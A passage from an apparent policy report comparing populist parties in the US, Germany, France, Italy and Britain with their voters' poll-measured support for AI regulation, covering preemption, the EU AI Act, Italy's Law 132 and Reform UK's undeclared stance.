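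Christian Britschgi of Reason, who likes data centers, was more willing to blame AI policy. He argued that an electorate hostile to data centers had punished Trump and his party for Trump's support of them, but he thought it would be silly to attribute such a lopsided result to one issue.

If Republican leaders believe that Iran and prices beat them, they have little reason to change their position on AI rules, even if many of their voters disagree with it. Buchanan's findings could support keeping that position or changing it. A strategist who reads that AI motivated 1% of voters will give the issue little attention. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents named AI companies and data centers along with health insurers and drug companies. That could be a problem for Republicans, because the AI industry's donors are close to a Republican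 president.

### AI policy since the election

Trump has not softened his support for the industry. Days after the election he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centers overseas, which would push more data centers towards American towns. Later in November he intervened at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him, and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board directly, according to Lau and colleagues.

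The Nvidia affair led some Republicans in Congress, as well as Democrats, to criticise how the administration had policed chip sales to China and to push for stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill. Export controls restrict who can buy American technology but put no safety duties on AI developers, so a Republican can support them while opposing every rule discussed so far.

The election has weakened Trump's position on preemption. In March the White House published a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's original AI act. Neither is a statute, and Colorado rewrote its law before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends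 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on those developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. On 19 November, with Democrats about to take over the House, Trahan published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", a federal minimum that states may exceed.

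Fiefia's bill, for example, would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. If the federal law allowed 30 days, Utah could not have imposed its shorter deadline under the original clause, but it could under a floor. A state that allowed 60 days would have to follow the federal limit of 30. A floor would be harder to apply when a state law is stricter than the federal one on reporting but looser on audits, because someone would have to decide which law protects people more.

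A federal floor would suit voters who want both levels of government to regulate, but it would give the industry much less than it wanted. Companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law as well as a federal one. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, said in December that the real question was whether there would be "a harmonized national approach or not" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His group had estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, based on its own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

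Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to pass AI rules in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill, an override would need two thirds of each chamber, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The views of Republican voters therefore still matter to federal AI policy, at least until Trump's term ends in January 2029.

Democrats haven't settled on a plan for AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own committees' authority. The states may act sooner. Democrats took full control of six more state governments, and many of their candidates had promised to deal with data centers and digital surveillance.

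If most new state AI laws now come from Democrats, Republican leaders will find it easier to present preemption as a defence against the other party, and their voters' support for state rules could weaken. Fiefia, a Republican, makes that argument harder to sustain because he plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's coming session, this time from the state Senate, where the last one failed.

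## Germany, France and Italy under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies directly in all 27 member countries, while Americans are still arguing about whether one federal law should override the states' AI rules. Nationalist parties in Germany, France and Italy therefore face the same law. Germany's AfD and France's National Rally are in opposition, while Brothers of Italy governs and has to help enforce the Act.

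The gap between populist leaders and their voters is harder to define in Europe because a nationalist leader can object to AI rules either for being too strict or for being made by the EU. A German voter who wants strict national rules could support a leader's attack on the EU's rules without wanting AI companies to be regulated less.

### What the Act requires

Most of a company's duties under the Act depend on what its AI system is for. The Act bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan count as high-risk, and their makers must manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Its developer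 must then test it for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

The European Parliament passed the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The mainstream groups supplied most of that majority, so the total is weak evidence of the nationalist parties' positions.

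In 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone most of the high-risk duties from that August to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The delay did not cover the duties on general-purpose models, so it affected the kind of rule covered in the University of Maryland's surveys more than AI safety rules for the most powerful models.

### What the three parties want

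The AfD objects both to Brussels setting AI rules and to strict rules. The cuts to EU bureaucracy it proposed in June 2026 would leave little capacity to enforce a law like the AI Act. The party has not said what German rules should contain, and its member of parliament Edgar Naujok praised Trump for loosening American ones. But the AfD has not rejected all rules, since someone in Europe would have to write and enforce the standards for the AI platform it proposes. Tobias Ebenberger's warning about uncontrolled superintelligence is also hard to reconcile with having no rules, though he did not endorse any particular law.

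The National Rally no longer wants France to leave the EU, but in her 2022 presidential programme Marine Le Pen proposed putting French constitutional law above European law. Under this proposal, the AI Act would apply in France only where it did not conflict with French constitutional rules. The proposal does not settle how strict AI rules should be, because a French government could use this power either to exempt companies from their duties or to impose heavier ones.

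Brothers of Italy has a clearer record because it governs. In November 2023, while negotiators were still writing the Act, the German, French and Italian governments proposed in a joint paper that developers of the most general models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules, with no penalties at first. Their proposal resembled the accord that Trump signed with six AI companies almost three years later. The negotiators kept binding duties, and in February 2024 Italy and all the other member governments endorsed the Act.

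Of the three governments behind the paper, only Italy's was populist. The Social Democrat Olaf Scholz led Germany at the time, and Emmanuel Macron was president of France. YouGov noted that national and EU leaders at the Paris summit of February 2025 generally adopted a "regulation out, investment in" stance, and Macron spoke of the need to "resynchronise with the rest of the world". Populists in the three countries are therefore not alone in wanting lighter rules than the public does, and voters who dislike that position cannot avoid it just by returning to a mainstream party.

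### Italy's Law 132

Italy was the first EU country to pass a national AI law to accompany the Act. The Senate approved it on 17 September 2025, according to GRIP's *Italy becomes first EU country to pass a national framework law*, which quotes the Meloni government's commitment to "human-centric, transparent and safe AI use." It took effect on 10 October as Law 132 of 2025.

The law uses the Act's definitions and does not impose any obligations beyond it, according to Jones Day's *Italy Leads the Way in Shaping National AI Legislation Within the EU* (2025). That is a fair description of what the law means for AI developers, but it needs some qualification for everyone else. Jones Day's own summary includes several requirements for people who use AI:

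- Organisations that use AI must tell the people affected in a clear and simple way.
- Employers must inform their staff about AI at work and give them access to the data it processes.
- In health care, researchers who process personal data to build AI models must first notify the data protection authority.
- People who misuse AI can face new criminal charges, including one for spreading harmful deepfakes.

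Italy's Law 132 may give a hospital in Milan or a logistics company in Bologna new duties, but a company that trains a large model there has the same safety duties as it would in Spain.

The Italian law also has a nationalist side. It directs public purchasing platforms to favour suppliers that keep data in data centers in Italy, and the state to promote AI in small Italian firms. The Agency for Digital Italy and the National Cybersecurity Agency check compliance with both the Italian law and the Act. Meloni could tell her voters that Italians were in charge of AI in Italy, although most of the rules binding developers came from the EU.

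A less-noticed article of Italy's AI law bans AI systems that could harm democratic institutions or the freedom of democratic debate. Verfassungsblog's *Italy's Constitutional Gamble* (2025) welcomes the aim but asks who decides when an AI system does such harm. Without clear guidance from judges, it argues, the ban could be merely symbolic or could give the government a tool of control. American Republicans made a similar argument about censorship, but in Italy a right-wing populist government wrote the rule. That suggests that fear of censorship depends partly on who holds power, and Meloni may like the ban less if another party's ministers apply it.

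Verfassungsblog also warns that Europe could end up with 27 different AI markets under nominally one law if every country adopts its own sector rules and favours its own firms. Industry made a similar complaint about differing rules across the 50 American states. The risk is smaller in Italy because Law 132 must be read in line with the Act, but the law left many details to government decrees due within a year of its taking effect.

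In May 2023 the pollster YouTrend found that 59% of Italians thought the state should regulate AI and ban some uses (ANSA, *Most Italians think AI needs regulating*, 2023). In the same survey 54% said they did not know enough about AI, so many of the 59% were probably expressing caution about an unfamiliar technology rather than support for any particular law.

### AfD voters compared with other Germans

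The best evidence of what AfD voters want on AI regulation is YouGov's September 2025 survey, which asked Germans to choose between effective regulation and free development. AfD voters were less likely than other Germans to choose regulation and more likely to be undecided, but no more likely to choose free development.

| German adults by 2025 vote | Effective regulation | Free development | Don't know | Regulation, among those who chose |
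|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens (103 asked) | 76% | 14% | 10% | 84% |
| SPD (152) | 63% | 16% | 21% | 80% |
| CDU/CSU (227) | 60% | 24% | 16% | 71% |
| AfD (171) | 52% | 18% | 30% | 74% |
| All adults (1,001) | 59% | 19% | 22% | 76% |

The last column excludes undecided respondents. On that measure, AfD voters favour regulation about as much as the average German and slightly more than voters of the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), the main centre-right party. The groups are so small that the difference between the two parties could easily be due to chance. Still, the survey offers no sign that AfD voters share Naujok's enthusiasm for deregulation.

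The undecided AfD voters are harder to explain. Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the reason, since 61% of AfD voters claimed to understand the issues around AI at least fairly well, against 58% of all adults. AfD voters also do not generally avoid answering. When YouGov asked whether AI would help or harm the European economy, 24% did not know, against 25% of all adults. One possible reason is the wording, which asked whether "governments" should put effective regulations in place. Someone who wants AI under control but has no faith in the government may find neither option acceptable. YouGov did not ask respondents why they were unsure, so this is a guess.

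The AfD has praised Trump's AI policy, but its voters are more pessimistic about AI than adults overall. In the same survey, 49% of them thought AI had a negative impact on society and 31% a positive one, compared with 42% and 37% of all adults. They were also more likely to expect AI to harm Europe's economy.

Opponents of strict rules in Europe usually argue that the continent is falling behind. Among AfD voters, 53% consider European technology companies inferior to Chinese ones, compared with 45% of all adults. Even so, fewer than one in five AfD voters chose free development. They may not blame regulation for the lag, or they may not care much whether Europe leads in technology.

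AfD voters see social media rules differently from AI rules. In YouGov's polling, 29% of AfD voters thought the EU's rules for social media companies were too relaxed, compared with 42% of all adults, and 17% thought them too tight. AfD voters opposed a ban on political advertising on social media by 48% to 37%. YouGov's *Where do Europeans stand on social media regulation?* (2025) suggests that such voters may expect tighter rules to be used against their own parties. That is plausible for the AfD, which depends heavily on social media to reach voters. AI rules about hiring software or dangerous models pose no such threat. If the EU began to use the AI Act mainly against political content, AfD voters might come to see it as they see the social media rules.

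### French and Italian voters

In all seven EU countries that YouGov surveyed, a majority chose regulation, from 55% in Romania to 73% in Spain, while 11% to 20% chose free development. In a research paper for YouGov, English, Posthofen and colleagues report that support for regulation was lowest in Romania and Germany, so support in France and Italy must be between Germany's 59% and Spain's 73%. Neither of YouGov's two published analyses breaks the French or Italian answers to this question down by party, and the figures for Germany's AfD voters don't show how National Rally or Brothers of Italy voters answered.

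People who want AI regulated do not necessarily dislike it. Spaniards were the most optimistic of the seven nationalities about AI's effect on society and also the most in favour of regulating it. The French were the most pessimistic, with 44% expecting a negative impact and 31% a positive one.

The research paper shows that populist voters in France and Italy use AI less than other voters. Le Pen's voters in the 2022 run-off were more likely than Macron's never to use it, and Brothers of Italy supporters were more likely never to use it than the voters of any other Italian party. Age may account for some of the difference. People who don't use AI have less to lose if rules slow it down.

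The closest French evidence by party comes from another YouGov survey, of 1,081 adults in January 2026, apparently run for the campaign group People vs Big Tech. The questions were about online safety and privacy, not AI. A month earlier, the European Commission had fined X, Elon Musk's social network, for breaking EU rules. YouGov asked whether the EU should go further if X did not correct the violations, and whether protecting Europeans online mattered more than a good relationship with the United States.

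| French adults, January 2026 | Le Pen voters | Macron voters | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU should act further against X if it does not comply | 63% | 88% | 76% |
| EU should not | 18% | 3% | 11% |
| EU protection online matters more, even if it damages relations with the US | 64% | 81% | 73% |
| Good relations with the US matter more, even if the EU relaxes its laws | 21% | 7% | 13% |

These results are awkward for a party that attacks Brussels, because the questions named the EU as the enforcer and Le Pen's voters backed EU enforcement by three to one. About 42% of those voters wanted X shut out of the European market, either instead of or in addition to further fines.

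The survey has two weaknesses as evidence about the National Rally. Respondents were told that X had broken the law before they answered the question about it, which makes further action sound like ordinary law enforcement. The survey also counts everyone who voted for Le Pen in the run-off as a Le Pen voter, including people who mainly wanted to stop Macron. But with 348 Le Pen voters in the sample, the margin of error is only about five points, so even a sizeable correction would leave a majority on the EU's side.

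Evidence from Italy is more limited. Brothers of Italy voters were the most likely of any Italian party's voters to say that social media rules were too relaxed, the reverse of the pattern in Germany. YouGov points out that their party is in government. The Italian result is what one would expect if populist voters resist rules because they fear that opponents will apply them, since that fear should fade once their own side is in charge.

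English and colleagues found that majorities supported enforcing rules on large technology companies even at the risk of annoying Trump, by 64% to 11% in Germany, 53% to 17% in France and 53% to 15% in Italy. They say Trump's unpopularity in Europe probably accounts for part of this support.

### Trust in the EU to regulate AI

In spring 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States, China and their own country to regulate AI effectively. YouGov's AI question did not mention the EU. Pew interviewed people in Europe by telephone. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that 43% of AfD supporters trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, against 78% of other Germans.

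"Supporters" here means people with a favourable view of the party, whether or not they vote for it. A Christian Democrat who likes the AfD counts, so Pew's 43% and YouGov's 52% are for overlapping but different groups.

| Party | Its role in spring 2025 | Trust the EU on AI: favourable to the party | Unfavourable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfD (Germany) | Opposition | 43% | 78% | 35 points |
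| Sweden Democrats | Backed the government from outside | 39% | 60% | 21 |
| Fidesz (Hungary) | Governing | 45% | 65% | 20 |
| Law and Justice (Poland) | Opposition | 32% | 51% | 19 |
| Vox (Spain) | Opposition | 50% | 65% | 15 |
| Greek Solution | Opposition | 27% | 42% | 15 |
| National Rally (France) | Opposition | 38% | 52% | 14 |
| Party for Freedom (Netherlands) | In the governing coalition | 60% | 72% | 12 |

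Reform UK's supporters fall in the middle of this range.

The gap between AfD supporters and other Germans in trust in the EU on AI is unusually large because other Germans trust the EU so much. AfD supporters trusted it about as much as the average Italian did (42%) and more than the average Greek (38%). In France, National Rally supporters were less trusting than AfD supporters, and only about half of the party's opponents trusted the EU, so a French politician who attacks Brussels over AI has a more receptive public than a German one.

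Brothers of Italy does not appear in Pew's comparison, which includes only statistically significant differences, and this suggests that its supporters' trust in the EU on AI was not clearly different from that of other Italians. Fidesz supporters trusted the EU much less than other Hungarians did, even though their party was governing at the time, so being in government cannot fully explain the Italian result. The difference may be due to how the leaders treated Brussels. Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, spent years in open conflict with the EU, while Meloni has mostly worked with it since taking office. Two countries are too few to tell whether voters take some of their view of the EU as a regulator from their leader or whether people who already distrusted Brussels preferred leaders who fought it.

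Supporters of all three parties were more likely than their opponents to trust the United States to regulate AI. Nationally, only 33% of people in Germany, 32% in Italy and 21% in France did, so copying Trump's approach would appeal more to these parties' supporters than to the public as a whole.

### Whether national rules would satisfy these voters

A leader who attacks Brussels but promises equally strict national rules may still agree with voters who want AI regulated. YouGov's respondents chose regulation by "governments", which could mean the German government as well as the EU. In the polls of AfD supporters, 52% chose regulation and 43% trusted the EU to provide it. If Pew and YouGov had polled the same people, between 9% and 52% of them would want regulation without trusting the EU to provide it. The range is wide because neither pollster asked both questions.

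No pollster in these surveys asked populist voters to choose between the AI Act and a national law with the same rules. A warehouse worker in Saxony who votes AfD and worries that software will reject his next job application might prefer a German inspector to a European one. But he would probably rather have a European inspector than none. The Act would give him something close to his first choice, because a national authority will supervise hiring systems.

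The promise of national rules is also difficult to keep, because the Act harmonises the law across the EU and a member country cannot simply replace it with its own version. A party that wants German rules has to persuade other countries to change the Act, or take Germany out of the EU's legal order. Until then, weakening the Act weakens the rules for every member country. The proposed American moratorium on state AI laws raised a similar problem, since it would have limited the states' power to set their own rules.

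By this standard, the AfD is at odds with roughly half of its voters. It opposes the European rules and has praised deregulation, but it calls for less EU bureaucracy without proposing a German AI law. Among its voters, those who chose regulation outnumber those who already agree with the party by almost three to one, though many others have no settled view and could be persuaded.

Meloni is much less exposed, because she accepted the Act, passed a national law alongside it and put Italian agencies in charge of checking compliance with both. Her government's early preference for codes of conduct over binding duties on the largest models suggests that she and her voters may still differ on AI safety rules. But she lost that argument in 2023, so Italian voters who want binding rules have them. National control may also have limited appeal in Italy. Poushter and colleagues found that only 37%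 of Italians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, slightly fewer than trusted the EU. Meloni's supporters probably trust it more, since in most of the countries Pew surveyed, people who backed the governing party had more faith in national regulation.

The National Rally falls between the two. Its argument about the primacy of French law fits the 62% of its supporters who do not express trust in the EU to regulate AI, but fits less well with the majority of Le Pen's 2022 voters who wanted the EU to stand up to X. Those voters may see no contradiction, because people can want a regulator to act without believing it will do the job well.

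The National Rally may soon have to take a clearer position. France elects a president in April 2027, and the AI Act's delayed duties on high-risk AI begin that December. The party has been able to treat the Act purely as someone else's rules, but a National Rally president would then be responsible for enforcing it in France, including its rules on hiring and lending.

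## Britain and Reform UK

Britain left the EU in 2020, so the AI Act does not apply there, and Parliament has not passed a general AI law of its own. Nigel Farage, who leads Reform UK, spent much of his career campaigning against the EU, but he cannot blame it for British AI rules, so his party would need another reason to oppose regulation.

Neither of the parties that have governed Britain since 2023 has made binding rules for AI developers. The Conservatives' 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators, such as the financial services regulator. Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most advanced models in its 2024 manifesto, but its government never introduced a bill. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models, but companies take part voluntarily. Labour's Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in summer 2026, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment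 Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports no progress on an AI bill under him either.

Parliament has legislated against some specific AI harms. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, bans tools that make fake nude images of real people. It also lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act, the main law on harmful internet content, to cover AI chatbots that produce illegal material, according to LBC's *Darren Jones says Westminster must get better at governing*. Darren Jones, then a senior minister, said that the EU regulated AI "quite badly" and stopped innovation, so British criticism of EU AI regulation is not limited to populists.

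After the summer's security incidents, Jones urged the United Nations to intervene against unsafe development of superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit it. The second reading was scheduled for 13 November, but such bills rarely become law without government backing. In October the government was still struggling to agree how far its rules should go (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). By December Burnham was warning that AI could develop faster than humans can control it (PoliticsHome, *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?*, 2026).

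### What Reform has said

Reform appears to have no settled policy on AI safety rules. The most developed statement from the party is an essay by Danny Kruger, a former Conservative MP whose job, according to d'Ancona's *Danny Kruger* (2026), is to prepare Reform for government. That job gives his views some weight, but one MP's essay does not commit the party. Towler compared the three parties' thinking on AI in mid-2026 in *The Question the Machine Asks* and preferred Reform's, but he relied on Kruger's essay, not on a manifesto or a speech by Farage.

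According to Towler, Kruger argues that AI changes the conditions of national life, as electricity and defence do, and that Britain should aim for sovereignty. He accepts that American companies will dominate for our lifetimes and doesn't propose a British rival to their big models. He wants Britain to become so useful to these companies that they depend on it too. This is not an especially populist idea, since Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) also recommends that Britain strengthen its sovereignty in technology by building the national strengths and alliances that give a middle-sized country leverage.

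Kruger's plan depends on data centers, which need planning permission and a lot of power. He would supply that power with more gas, nuclear and renewables. Reform's planning proposals would speed up development in general, according to Rud Pedersen's *Reform UK Business Day*. If the party applies them to data centers, it could face local opposition, as Republicans did in Ohio.

None of this settles whether a company should have to test a model before releasing it. The comparison with electricity and defence could support strict rules, because Britain licenses electricity generators and controls arms exports. Kruger ends with Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, and Towler draws from it a principle of "human supremacy". Under this principle, people should refuse a machine that cannot be made to serve them, however much growth it might bring. Taken literally, that would justify something like Sobel's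 ban on superintelligence. But the principle specifies no regulator or penalty, and a politician who opposes every AI law could also endorse it.

Farage's general approach to business points towards lighter rules for AI. He has promised a bonfire of business regulation and the most pro-business government in modern times, according to Briefly's *Nigel Farage to promise business deregulation in economic policy speech*. These promises were not about AI, and a party can cut planning rules for factories while wanting safety tests for advanced models, but anyone in Reform who wanted a new AI regulator would have to justify the exception.

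Reform's closest thing to a commitment on AI regulation is its July 2025 promise to repeal the Online Safety Act, which it says leads to censorship. Repeal would also remove the legal basis for the new powers over chatbots, unless Reform replaced them. Its objection resembles JD Vance's argument that officials will use safety rules to control speech, and it doesn't apply very well to tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

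Reform has been able to leave the rest open partly because there has been no government AI bill for its MPs to vote on.

### What Reform's voters want

YouGov asked British adults the same question it asked Germans. English and colleagues found that 78% wanted effective regulation even if it slowed AI development, and 8% wanted AI to develop freely with less regulation. This was the largest majority for regulation in any country they surveyed.

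No breakdown by party was published, but 8% chose free development, which limits how many Reform supporters can have done so. In a December 2025 survey, about 23% of adults intended to vote for Reform. If everyone in the 8% supported Reform, they would make up 35% of the party's supporters (8 ÷ 23). The real share is surely well below that, because some of them must support other parties. The calculation combines two surveys, each with its own sampling error, but the errors would have to be very large for a majority of Reform supporters to favour free development.

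The 23% comes from *What the UK public thinks about AI*, a report on a survey by the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights. YouGov collected answers from 2,911 UK adults, including extra samples of ethnic minority voters and people in closely fought seats, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the population. Much of the report advises campaigners on winning support for AI regulation, so it is best read alongside the polls that advocates sponsor.

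In this survey, 78% wanted the government to have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, while 10% trusted companies to manage safety voluntarily. By the same reasoning, at most 43% of Reform supporters can have trusted the companies. This limit is looser than the first but more reliable, because it uses a single survey.

The researchers also sorted respondents into six groups by their attitudes to AI. Roughly three quarters of Reform's support came from three of them:

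| Group | Share of adults | Would vote Reform | Have used AI tools | Concerned about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | 40% | 31% | 83% |
| Alarmed Populists | 20% | 25% | 52% | 97% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11% | 34% | 44% | 62% |

Among Alarmed Populists, at least 94% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe. They don't represent Reform supporters as a whole, because slightly more of them would vote Green (28%) than Reform. But most Reform supporters belong to groups that use AI less than average and are mostly worried about it, so probably few of them want the AI industry left unregulated. English and colleagues similarly found that Reform supporters were no more likely than other people to use AI every week, after controlling for age, education and other characteristics.

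In October 2023, ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, commissioned a YouGov poll on more specific policies. *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that 78% supported a global watchdog for AI and 60% supported a treaty banning AI smarter than humans. It gives separate figures for Conservative and Labour voters on some questions but none for Reform, which was then a much smaller party.

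It does compare people who voted to leave the EU with people who voted to remain. Leave voters were almost as likely as Remain voters to support the watchdog (81% to 85%) and more likely to support the treaty (69% to 60%). Leave voters are an imperfect stand-in for Reform voters, since most of them have never voted for the party. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people who rejected EU membership also reject international rules on AI.

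ControlAI and YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults in January 2025. Of these, 71% supported a licensing system for AI development, 82% supported mandatory testing of advanced models by the government's institute, and 73% wanted to halt the quick development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) has no breakdown by party. Most of the questions asked only whether respondents approved of a policy, and ControlAI, the sponsor, wants these policies. The later question that made respondents choose between government powers and voluntary safety is therefore better evidence on compulsory rules, though it did not mention licensing.

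The British Social Attitudes survey is a long-running academic study with no sponsor campaigning for AI rules. In its chapter on AI, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) found that support for regulating AI was equally high among the most right-wing third of respondents and the most left-wing third.

The two groups did disagree about AI itself. The researchers asked how beneficial and how worrying people found eight uses of AI, then subtracted the concern score from the benefit score, so a positive result means the benefits outweigh the concerns. For software that decides welfare eligibility, the right-wing group scored +0.2 and the left-wing group −0.6. For facial recognition in policing, the scores were +1.5 and +0.8. Right-wing respondents were more comfortable with several uses of AI but wanted regulation just as much. The researchers note that earlier American studies found conservatives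 opposed government oversight of AI even though they considered AI risky.

This finding doesn't necessarily apply to Reform's voters, because the survey's left-right scale mostly measures economic views, such as whether the government should redistribute income and whether big business exploits workers. A retired miner who votes Reform over immigration may well be in the left-wing third. But support for regulation was equally high at both ends, so where he falls on the scale shouldn't matter much.

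### Reining in billionaires

The December 2025 survey reports Reform supporters' answers to one policy choice, which was not about AI. Respondents chose between two aims, to "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" or to "encourage and support business and engineers to drive growth".

| Would vote for | Rein in billionaires | Support business | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 90% | 6% | 4% |
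| Labour | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| Reform | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| Conservatives | 47% | 49% | 4% |

The survey included about 640 Reform supporters, so the margin of error on the 55% is four to six points after weighting. It is therefore not quite certain that a majority chose to rein in billionaires, but that option's 21-point lead is too large to be chance. The result is also awkward for Farage, because his promise of the most pro-business government in modern times sounds much like the option that 34% of Reform supporters chose.

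*What the UK public thinks about AI* goes further and calls this the only argument tested that bridges the divide between Green and Reform voters. It recommends presenting AI regulation as a way to limit the power of technology billionaires. That may be good advice, but the survey question does not show that it would work. Respondents did not hear an argument for AI rules and then say whether it had persuaded them. The word "unchecked" also makes the first option easier to choose, and a Reform supporter could want higher taxes on billionaires and have no opinion about AI. Testing the advice would require giving the billionaire argument to a random half of a sample before asking everyone about a particular AI law.

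Elon Musk owns one of the leading AI companies, and 44% of Reform voters view him favourably, compared with 3% of Green voters. Some of the Reform supporters who want to rein in billionaires may make an exception for him or may have had other billionaires in mind. A campaign against technology billionaires in general could therefore win over more Reform voters than one against Musk.

### A gap, a silence or an undecided question

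Reform UK has not said whether AI developers should have to test their models or submit to audits, so it is best described as having no position yet on AI safety rules. Labour, the governing centre-left party, promised binding rules in 2024 but had not introduced them by the autumn of 2026, which makes it the British party most clearly at odds with public opinion.

The evidence of a gap between Reform and its supporters is better on social media rules. English and colleagues found that only 5% of British adults thought the rules for social media companies were too tight, so at most about 22% of Reform supporters can have thought so, yet the party wants to repeal the main law, the Online Safety Act. A voter could dislike the Act and still want tougher rules of another kind. Reform's supporters are less suspicious of online regulation than AfD voters. They supported a ban on political advertising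 on social media by a net 19 points, whereas AfD voters opposed one by a net 11.

Reform has little reason to hurry on AI. When the December 2025 survey asked which issues mattered most, 29% chose the cost of living and 23% immigration, while AI was in the low single digits. *What the UK public thinks about AI* nevertheless argues that worry about AI is helping to change how people vote, with anxious voters who distrust the government moving to Reform and those who still have some faith in it moving to the Greens. Its own regional figures fit this poorly. Complete distrust of the government on AI was lower in Scotland (51%) than in the East Midlands (64%), but Reform had gained more in Scotland (21 points, against 11). People leaving Labour over prices or immigration may also happen to be worried about AI.

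A government bill would make it harder for Reform to stay uncommitted. If Burnham proposed giving the AI Security Institute the power to block a dangerous model, Farage could oppose it as more red tape, which would fit his economic promises and his closeness to Trump. That would put him at odds with most of the public and, very probably, most of his own voters. He could also support it on grounds of national sovereignty, since most of the companies affected would be American. In the December 2025 survey, 69% of adults said that relying on American technology made Britain too dependent on foreign powers. The party could use the language of Kruger's essay to make that argument. Britain does not have to hold a general election until August 2029, so Reform could face a vote on AI in Parliament well before it has to write a manifesto.

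## Rules that cost speed against China, and rules made with other countries

Republican voters have more reasons to object to an international agreement on AI than to a national testing law. An agreement could slow American companies while China pulls ahead, which is Trump's main argument against slowing down. It would also give foreign governments a say in American rules. Most polls on AI regulation mention neither problem. The few pollsters who raised them got quite different answers depending on whether they asked about national rules, agreements between governments or international bodies.

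### National rules that might cost the lead

Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, asked about this tradeoff most directly. In April 2026 it asked 2,702 registered voters whether they would want stricter AI rules even if that could mean ceding the lead in AI to China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority chose the stricter rules. Republicans were more opposed than Democrats or independents, but more of them supported stricter rules than opposed them, even with China in the question. Swartz gives no percentages by party, so Republican support could be a narrow plurality or a solid majority.

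In an earlier survey, from March 2025, the stated drawback was that American companies would become less competitive globally, and he reports that a majority in every party supported stricter rules. For April 2026 he says only that Republican supporters outnumbered opponents. If he chose those words carefully, Republican support may have fallen below half, perhaps because the later question named China. But he presents the two surveys as a consistent pattern, so he may have been imprecise.

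Politico's spring poll suggests that the true share of Trump voters who put safety first, even if China developed AI faster, is around half. The poll found 54% among those outside the MAGA movement and 42% among those inside it, so the overall share must lie between the two.

The Fox News poll of December 2025 found a much larger majority for caution. Among 1,001 registered voters, 8 in 10 preferred careful development that manages the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities of every group chose caution, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to want speed. Fox News presented China as a reason to hurry but did not tell voters that careful development would mean losing the US lead, so they could choose caution and assume that America would stay ahead anyway. Change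 Research ruled out that assumption by telling its respondents that the lead was at stake.

| Poll | What rules or caution might cost | Republicans' answer, unless another group is named |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May 2026 | Less priority for innovation | 77% put protecting the public first |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Less speed in staying ahead of countries like China | Majority for caution, no figure |
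| America's New Majority Project, May 2024 | China could become the world leader in AI | All voters: 50% for limits, 33% for speed |
| Politico, spring 2026 | China develops AI faster | Trump voters: between 42% and 54% for safety |
| Swartz, April 2026 | The United States could lose its lead to China | More for stricter rules than against, no figure |

Republican support is about three quarters when the stated drawback is a vague loss of innovation and about half when it is China taking the lead. The questions differ in other ways too, so the comparison is rough. But in the poll for America's New Majority Project, support for limits among all voters fell from 66% to 50% after the same respondents heard about China. National rules therefore still have more Republican supporters than opponents, but a politician who campaigns on the China argument could probably make a popular law contested.

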